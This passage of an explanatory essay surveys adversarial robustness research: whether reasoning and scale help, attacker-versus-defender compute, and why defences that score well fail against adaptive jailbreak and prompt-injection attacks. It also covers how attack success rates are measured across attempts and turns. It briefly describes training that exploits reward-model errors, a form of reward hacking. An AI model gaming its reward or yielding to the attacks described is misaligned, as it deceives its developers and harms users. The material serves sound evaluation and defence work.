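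Longer reasoning did little against one type of misuse attack, in which an automated attacker rewrote a forbidden request until its purpose was no longer obvious. Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the rewritten request often didn't clearly break the developer's policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but may still find loopholes in the law. More capability won't settle what a model should refuse if its developer hasn't decided.

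Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps.

Images gave the weakest results. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues in which altered photographs fooled an image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps only if the attacked input resembles something in the model's training. A model that can't make sense of an altered image has no reliable information to reason from.

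The researchers tested this on three image-reading models of similar design. The attacker had full access to each model and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers repeated a security instruction five times in the prompt as a simple way to add computation.

| Adversarial training | Steps to a successful attack, no instruction | Steps with the instruction repeated five times |
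|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The instruction added about one step for the model without adversarial training and 38 steps for the model with the most adversarial training. A second test, which let the models reason about 200 images altered in advance, supports the hypothesis less strongly. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points without adversarial training and by 11 points with extensive adversarial training, a difference of only nine images.

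A much larger model didn't make up for missing adversarial training. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, fell from 63.5% accuracy on ordinary images to 27.0% on altered ones. The small model with extensive adversarial training got 62.0% on both, though it chose from fewer possible answers. The extra computing that developers buy for other reasons therefore seems to amplify existing robustness, which makes adversarial training more worthwhile.

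### Attackers use capable models too

A more capable model can also help the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which language models tried to jailbreak other language models, in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

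This is encouraging for a company with the most capable model, as long as its attackers have only weaker ones. Once the company sells access to that model, attackers may be able to use it too. A model that stays in use for years will also face attackers with better tools than existed at its release. If attackers and targets improve together, the gap between them may stay the same, and so may the ASR.

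Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by computing. They asked how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On their spam task, the relationship was roughly

A = c × Dˢ, with s below 1

where *A* is the attacker's computing, *D* is the defender's, and *c* and *s* are constants for a model of a given size. If *s* were 0.5, an invented figure, a defender who doubled its spending would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested. Larger models did raise the attacker's bill, however, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually become cheaper than attack. These were small models by current standards, and the defender used only one method, so it is a long way from there to a forecast about commercial systems.

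### Models that help to train other models

FAR AI, a research nonprofit where most of Howe's co-authors worked, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that attackers may also come from inside the training process. Developers often train a model with the help of other models. The usual example is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how much people would like an answer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

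If the reward model wrongly gives some bad answers high scores, training pushes the main model towards those answers. Training can find these errors as an attacker would, even if no one intends an attack. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, and developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. FAR AI rates the risk as high wherever a helper model supplies the training signal. The risk is lower when the helper is only used to inspect the finished model, because the main model then gets no direct reward for fooling it.

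FAR AI doubts that greater capability will make helper models robust. Its main evidence is KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, thousands of times more than it needs for superhuman play. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

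One reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model is currently producing, not about every possible input. If people keep rating fresh answers, they will see the exploits and mark them down, and the developer can update the reward model before training goes much further. On this view, poor robustness just means the developer needs more human ratings. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and companies have commercial reasons to fix a reward model that spoils their product. Some training methods also don't use a separate reward model.

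The reply is persuasive for mistakes that people can see. A chatbot that produces gibberish is hard to sell, so its developer will notice early and pay to fix it. Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer attacked examples also supports the reply. But the number of ratings required could grow faster than people can supply them, especially if developers want models to do things that no human does well. Raters may also miss an exploit that looks like good work, in which case the company gets no complaint to act on and the reward model learns to reward the exploit. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this will happen, and neither side has measured it.

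FAR AI and the optimists partly agree about incentives. FAR AI wrote in 2023 that people were mostly not yet losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities, and it expected spending on robustness to rise enormously once much of the world economy depended on AI. It worried that the money would arrive too late. Its subjective estimates were a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before the economy became that dependent, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. The optimistic reply also relies on companies paying for repairs, so it doesn't show that robustness improves without an incentive. It applies to failures that make a product worse for the paying customer, but not to many attacks in which an outsider targets the model and someone else bears the loss.

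## Why do defences with good test scores fail against attackers who adapt?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a different attack might fool it on the same input. Many defences have scored well because their developers tried only weak attacks, or attacks designed for an earlier defence. These defences then failed against attackers who had studied how they worked.

### What a failed attack leaves open

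A larger sample makes an estimate of clean accuracy more precise. Robust accuracy has a second source of error, which a larger sample doesn't reduce:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of inputs where a successful change exists but the attack missed it

The last term is never negative, so a measured figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose some permitted change would fool a model on 700 of 1,000 images, but the tester's attack finds such a change for only 300. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 70%, when the true figure is 30%. Running the same attack on a million images would make the 70% estimate more precise, but would not move it closer to 30%.

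As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out, one working attack refutes a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can work. A mathematical proof can sometimes do this. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a model that reads handwritten digits and has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks lowered its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Proofs are much less useful for harder tasks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guarantees from one leading method take a lot of computing and typically cover only changes even smaller than those a person would miss.

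The formula also shows that a developer can improve a defence's score by reducing the number of inputs on which an attacker could succeed, or by making the tester's attack miss more often without protecting the model. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn that developers who judge models by a weak attack may end up with models that resist only that attack. They cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero by using a different type of attack.

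This can happen without anyone cheating. Carlini and colleagues observe that people who have worked hard on a defence easily assume that it works, especially when the first attacks fail. They advise authors to then try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't. An author who follows this advice spends more time on the paper, and the defence's score can only stay the same or fall.

### Image defences tested a second time

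Most attacks on image models follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the model's loss. Some defences make the gradient random, zero or misleading. The attack then fails to find images that fool the model, although such images still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in their 2018 paper.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Against new attacks, six of those seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47%.

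*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists five warning signs of the problem. One is that the attack's success rate doesn't rise when the tester permits larger changes to the input. The list was meant to expose faulty tests, and the paper warned that it might not catch every case. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound, even though a weak defence could also pass the checklist.

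Researchers did start to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and got past every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

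A common mistake was to test a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and the developers of all but one accepted the findings. The developers of the remaining defence didn't reply.

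### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to stop researchers from choosing which attacks to test their own defences against. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as a failure if any of them fools the model. The variety helps because a defence that defeats one type of attack may do nothing against another.

Under AutoAttack, all but one of 49 models from recent papers had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. On average, AutoAttack used about as much computing as the original tests, so the defences' developers could have found most of these errors without a larger budget.

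The errors also changed which defences looked best. Of the 49 models, 25 were for CIFAR-10 and faced the same limit on pixel changes:

| CIFAR-10 model | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank by reported figure | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported figure | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Second-highest | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Third-highest | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
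| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

A reader who trusted the papers would have picked a model less robust than the much older one by Mądry and colleagues. Some papers computed their figures on only part of the test set, but that can't plausibly explain drops of 30 or 40 points.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim that it finds every weakness. RobustBench uses it as the standard set of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each model. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

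Weak tests still got through peer review years later. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated a defence from a top computer security conference. The model was 92% accurate on unmodified images, and its accuracy on a subset of images rose to 100% under its authors' own attack, which meant the attack was not working. When Carlini changed one character of the test code, accuracy fell to 5%.

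The talk doesn't name the defence, but its details resemble those of SABRE, which was accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that the SABRE paper claimed about 93% accuracy against changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey, an impossible result. The SABRE paper also reported about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on handwritten digits, when the correct figure is about 90%, which made SABRE look like a much bigger advance than it was. Its authors had run no adaptive attack. They had counted AutoAttack as one, but AutoAttack is the same for every defence. Correcting an error in the evaluation code reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. The authors revised the defence three times, and Carlini broke each version.

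### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for chatbots and agents have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defences fall into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt, telling the model to keep to the user's task. Others train the model on examples of known attacks. A third group uses filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. The last group relies on a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

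| Group | Defence | ASR of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
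| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Earlier results were much better. Against the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign reported 2% on the same benchmark, and Data Sentinel reported detecting almost every attack.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants had many more chances than a single program, but real attackers can also work in large numbers.

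The success rates aren't comparable across defences, because each test followed the set-up of the original paper. The attackers also had ample computing power and many attempts. In one type of attack, they had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, or 160 attempts in total. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 160 would succeed 96% of the time. Persistence alone can therefore turn a low success rate per attempt into a high overall rate, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. The results show that determined attackers can beat these defences, but not how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

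They judge that adaptive testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than testing was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. Developers often reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. The comparison slightly overstates how good earlier testing was, since by Tramèr and colleagues' count almost nobody ran adaptive tests on image defences in 2017 either. But image researchers had automated attacks that worked well, while those who now test language models have weaker tools, though they can learn from the earlier failures.

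*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap when comparing the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against static attacks, including MetaSecAlign, had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

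Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The static attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40, drawn from what the paper calls a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, the comparison overstates the effect of adapting. He and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, and they report an ASR below 10% for it under each of six adaptive attacks. That result is stronger evidence than a static score, but it still shows only that those six attacks mostly failed.

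Carlini co-authored the 2018, 2020 and 2025 papers, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. But three separate teams (Uesato and colleagues, Croce and Hein, and He and colleagues) also found that defences did worse under stronger attacks.

### Why language models are harder to test

In his talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do this for a language model. One reason is that automated attacks work less well on text. Pixel values can change by tiny steps, so a program can follow the gradient, but text changes a whole word or word fragment at a time. People still find better attacks by trial and error than programs do, so a tester can't simply run a program to search for the worst case.

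Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is also difficult. Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) describes several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so the tester wrongly records the attack as a failure. And if a defence uses the same judge to block harmful answers, it will get a perfect score however many the judge misses.

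*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that testers have lost a useful way to check their attacks. With image models, they can remove the limit on pixel changes. The attacker can then replace a photograph with a different one, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Testers of chatbots already let the attacker type anything, so they have no limit to remove, and automated attacks often fail even on models with no added defence. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

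Results are also hard to reproduce. Companies update their models without announcing it, and outsiders often can't tell whether an old attack stopped working because the model improved or because the company added a filter for that attack. Schwinn and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that combine different kinds of harm in one score. If a developer never tried to stop its model from reproducing copyrighted text, the model will look less robust on a benchmark that includes copyright, even if attacks don't change its behaviour.

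Language models may still be easier to defend than image classifiers. Rando and colleagues mention the argument that a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour, while a classifier has to give the right answer every time. Filters can also use the meaning of a text, which gives them more information than tiny changes to pixels do. Carlini accepts that text may be the easier problem, but says he wouldn't be able to tell whether someone had solved it.

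### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers split the problem into parts they can measure. A benchmark could test only whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which is much easier to check than harmfulness in general. Researchers would work on open models, whose versions don't change without notice, and compare results on shared leaderboards. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their own models available for research.

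Their most useful suggestion is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The testers know that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails to find one, they know it has missed something. They can't know this with an ordinary chatbot. In the formula above, true robustness is zero by design, so any apparent robustness comes from the attack's own misses. Researchers could compare attacks this way before using them to judge defences.

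An attack that is good at finding keys may be bad at finding jailbreaks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tasks may draw research away from real threats. They note that image models which resisted small pixel changes could still fail when someone changed the colours, and that people, not programs, discovered that rewording a request could jailbreak most leading chatbots. A narrow benchmark would probably have missed both problems. Such a benchmark is better suited to measuring whether attack and defence methods are improving than whether a product is safe.

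### Are adaptive tests worth the cost?

Adaptive tests require skilled people and a lot of computing power, and two teams may get different results because one tried harder. A developer could reasonably prefer a less demanding static benchmark because others can repeat it.

The evidence from image models doesn't support the complaint that testing takes too many resources. AutoAttack didn't need to be adjusted for each defence and needed no more computing than researchers were already using on average, and Tramèr et al. relied on well-known tools. The complaint is stronger for language models. He et al. cut their adaptive test from 420 cases to 40 because running every attack on every case would have been too expensive. Schwinn et al. expect that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to check other people's defences.

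Adaptive scores from different teams are hard to rank, but they are still useful. Each gives an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and the lowest bound found so far is the most informative. Static scores are easy to compare, but the comparison may not identify the more robust defence, as the reported CIFAR-10 figures showed.

Developers can save money by first testing a defence against old, published attacks. If it fails, they don't need to pay anyone to design new ones. If it passes, they still know little about how it will do against a determined attacker, so an adaptive test is then worth paying for. Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic authors first attack their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might be weak, and then release code that makes it easy for others to attack it too.

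## What should a robustness score measure and report?

Two teams can attack the same model and correctly report attack success rates (ASRs) of 2% and 60%. One may have allowed the attacker a single attempt and the other a hundred, or they may have defined success differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a clinical trial that follows patients on a new drug for two years and everyone else for three. The drug could show a higher survival rate only because its patients were followed for less time.

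Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. First, the tests must estimate comparable quantities, so they need matching definitions of success, similar requests and similar limits on the attacker. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately. Searching for the word "sorry" is a poor way to judge whether an answer is harmful, and repeating the search on more answers won't make it more accurate. A reader can check these conditions only if the tester states the choices behind the number.

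### Requests, responses and attempts

The tester has to choose whether to calculate the attack success rate (ASR) over requests or responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that a common ASR for jailbreaks is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one response succeeds, which differs from the share of responses that succeed. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The ASR by response is 5%. The ASR by request is 50% if the harmful responses come from 50 different requests, but 5% if they all come from the same five.

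ASR at *k* makes the number of attempts explicit. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts on a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios in the test. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This is how a 2% chance per attempt would become 96% over the 160 attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

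### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts

We can check the formula against figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The second column below starts from the reported 4.7% and assumes that all scenarios are alike.

| Attempts | Formula, all scenarios alike | Reported ASR | Formula, some scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
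| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Press accounts disagree about which test produced the reported figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model identifies the test with one, ten and a hundred attempts as the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also names a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat attributes the figures to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but the card gives different results for those tests: 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 when the model reasons at length. The card presents the benchmark results only as charts, and the reported figures come from Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), which transcribes Anthropic's launch chart. They probably cover indirect prompt injection, direct attacks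 and jailbreaks together, since the order of the models matches the card's description of the combined test.

Gray Swan built this benchmark from attacks that had already worked on several models, so 4.7% isn't the success rate of a typical attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15 for a later Claude model, but they come from a different benchmark and can't be compared with the 4.7%.

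At a hundred attempts, the simple formula is wrong by 36 points. One possible reason is that the scenarios aren't alike. If scenario *i* has its own chance of success pᵢ, the formula becomes

ASR at k = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

which can never be higher than the simple formula with the average *p*. The easy scenarios fall early, and further successes on them add nothing to the ASR. The hard ones may hold out through all hundred attempts. The last column of the table assumes that attacks have a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and never work in the rest. This invented split fits the reported figures closely.

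The attempts may also be correlated. An attacker who rewords an idea that has just failed will probably fail again, so ten such attempts are less likely to produce a success than ten independent ones. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's Shade tests the attacker did adapt, but its success rate was still far below the formula's prediction. With standard reasoning, the ASR against Opus 4.5 was 0.7% at one attempt and 17.5% at 200, while the formula gives about 75% at 200.

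### Predicting a longer attack

The reason for the shortfall matters to anyone who expects more than a hundred attempts. If 37% of scenarios really are immune, the ASR will stay at 63% however long the attacker continues. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a less comforting model. They assume that the chances pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between zero and one. For large *k*, this gives

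share of scenarios not yet broken ≈ A / k^α

where *A* is a constant and α is small if many scenarios have a success chance close to zero. Every tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred, a factor of 0.56. Another tenfold increase would leave about 21% unbroken, for an ASR of roughly 79% at a thousand attempts. Three published percentages can't tell us whether 63% or 79% is the better forecast, but the results for each scenario would help.

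Developers can make such forecasts without running thousands of attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values apply only to the requests, model, attack and judge used in the test.

They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack ranks higher. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one attack method had a lower ASR than another with one attempt but a higher ASR with 15. A developer who tested only single attempts would have prioritized defending against the method that was less successful over 15 attempts.

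Using the simple formula on a small sample causes a different error. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recommends a standard correction. If *c* of *n* attempts on a scenario succeeded, the estimate of ASR at *k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include at least one success:

1 − (number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k from all n attempts)

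If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible groups of five attempts include that success, so the estimated ASR at five is 50%. Putting the 10% success rate into the simple formula gives 41%.

ASR at *k* suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as a thief who wants one payment. Someone who sells jailbreaks needs them to work reliably. For that case, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts the requests on which all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 3% chance of succeeding on all five.

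### One message or a conversation

Many benchmarks use single-turn tests, which give the attacker one message and judge the one reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or approaching it gradually. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that counting a success at any turn gives the attacker several chances, much like ASR at *k*. To compare attack methods fairly, it therefore judges only the final turn. A company that wants to know its users' total exposure should also count the earlier successes.

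Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 commercial models and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks on them. The table shows seven of the results.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
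| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning looked equally weak in the single-turn test, but they had the lowest and highest attack success rates of all 15 models in the multi-turn test. Among the models that looked strong in the single-turn test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had attack success rates about half a percentage point apart in that test and more than 13 points apart in the multi-turn test.

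Switching on reasoning cut Grok's multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points. This is only one model, but it suggests that a customer's choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of supplier. Anthropic's card reports a similar result from a test of computer-use agents without added safeguards, where Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 28.6% after 200 attempts with standard reasoning and 0.0% with extended reasoning. Customers may therefore learn little about the version they will use from a score reported without the model's settings.

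The difference between Cisco's two columns reflects more than the effect of extra turns. An attacker whose first message works can stop there, so extra turns should not make a model look safer. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models looked 26 to 35 points safer with extra turns, which suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in other ways. The margins of error are also probably too narrow. They assume that the attacks are independent, but the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

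*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that make payments, gives another reason for caution about multi-turn averages. At its middle difficulty levels, attacks using forged receipts led to unauthorised payments in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The rates for other classes of attack barely changed. Nearly all of the increase came from one weakness that a developer could try to fix, but the total alone would have suggested that conversations make agents weaker in general.

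### Cisco's thresholds for review

Conley and Chang propose three rules for companies that release or deploy models:

1. Publish the ASR for each type of multi-turn strategy, such as role-play or gradual escalation, with every release.
2. Hold a release for review if the ASR rises by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most successful attack procedures or the three weakest content types.
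3. Review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points.

Good evidence supports the first rule. The average attack success rate (ASR) across all models ranged only from about 20% to 30% between strategies, but within each strategy the strongest and weakest models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The 3-point threshold looks too tight. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn score, which was 2.11 points. That margin is for all 2,006 prompts, but the rule applies to individual procedures and content types, which have fewer prompts. With 200 prompts and an ASR of 25%, the margin is about 6 points for one release and 8.5 for the difference between two. A developer following the rule would often hold back a release because of chance variation, unless they ran many more prompts of each type.

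The 15-point rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR. It would not flag a model with a 60% ASR in both tests. The rule helps find models that one test alone would misrepresent, but a release gate would also need a limit on the ASR itself.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains if customers conclude that models need outside protection. SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", to tools such as filters and monitoring. Cisco's team also chose the prompts, favouring some that were already known to work, and judged the outcomes by its own method. The changes in ranking are too large for sampling error to explain, but an independent team should repeat the test before anyone uses it to choose a supplier.

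### The model alone or the whole product

Cisco tested models without the filters and instructions that companies add to their products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang reasonably argues that such protections reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the reduction can be large, as it was with Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. A customer needs the score for the product, while a developer also needs the score for the model alone, to see how much of the product's robustness comes from the added protections.

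Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser extension both with and without safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the earlier safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. A single figure for the protected product would not have shown how little the earlier safeguards reduced the success rate.

These are percentages of the attacks that the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and may never reach some of the planted text. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If there were 20 environments and the model encountered every attack, an ASR of 1.4% would mean 28 successes. The attacker would have broken 5% of the environments if all 28 came from one, and 100% if they were spread across all 20.

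A safeguard that reduces the success of single attacks can also fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer, safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with standard reasoning from 28.4% to 18.9% at one attempt. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them.

That rise is probably chance. Every 200-attempt result in the table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests the test had only 14 scenarios and the attacker succeeded in one more of them against the safeguarded model. The small sample also makes the 0.0% for Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning weaker evidence than it looks. If the attacker's true success rate were 19%, a sample of 14 scenarios would still show no successes about 5% of the time. Anthropic described the test as saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks.

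### Degrees of harm and the worst case

An attack success rate (ASR) usually counts a vague answer and a complete set of instructions as equal successes. *AMT-X* (2026) scored the same multi-turn attacks by a lenient standard, which required one important usable detail, and a strict one, which required complete and workable information. The ASR was 19 to 33 points lower by the strict standard. A developer can therefore make a model look considerably more robust by defining success strictly, and a critic can make the same model look worse by defining it leniently.

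The strict ASR also ranged from 66.7% to 78.6% when the researchers repeated the same 42 attacks. The difference is only five attacks, but it is larger than many of the gaps between models on a leaderboard.

The judge also makes errors. When *SEMA-Auto* had one widely used AI judge reassess responses it had already marked as successful attacks, the judge gave the same verdict 92% of the time. Anthropic says the Claude model that graded its browser tests sometimes counts a failed attack as a success but rarely misses a real one. The reported ASR is therefore too high if anything, which is the safer error. A tester can measure both kinds of error by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

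An average over classes of attack can hide a serious weakness. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time with each of four classes and 42% with a fifth. The average is 10%, the same as for a model that fails 10% of the time against all five. An attacker who knows about the fifth class will use only that one. The success rate for the worst class is therefore closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. It is also the most affected by chance, because testers usually make fewer attempts in each class than in the whole test and then pick the highest result. They can correct for this by testing the worst class again with fresh attacks.

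### Effort, and the difference an attack makes

Some testers measure how much work a successful attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how many hours its experts needed to find a jailbreak. Hours are easier to convert into a price than percentages are. If an expert charges $200 an hour and needs 40 hours, the attack costs $8,000, so an attacker who expects to gain less than that has no reason to pay for it. The measure also still distinguishes between models when short tests no longer find any successful attacks.

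The main weakness of measuring how long experts take to break a system is that the result depends on which experts are chosen. People who have broken an earlier version may need much less time than newcomers, and with only a few experts, one lucky guess can change the result. If the experts give up after 40 hours, we learn only that a successful attack would take them longer than that. The measured time also applies only to the first attacker. Once someone posts a jailbreak that works on many requests, other people can copy it in minutes.

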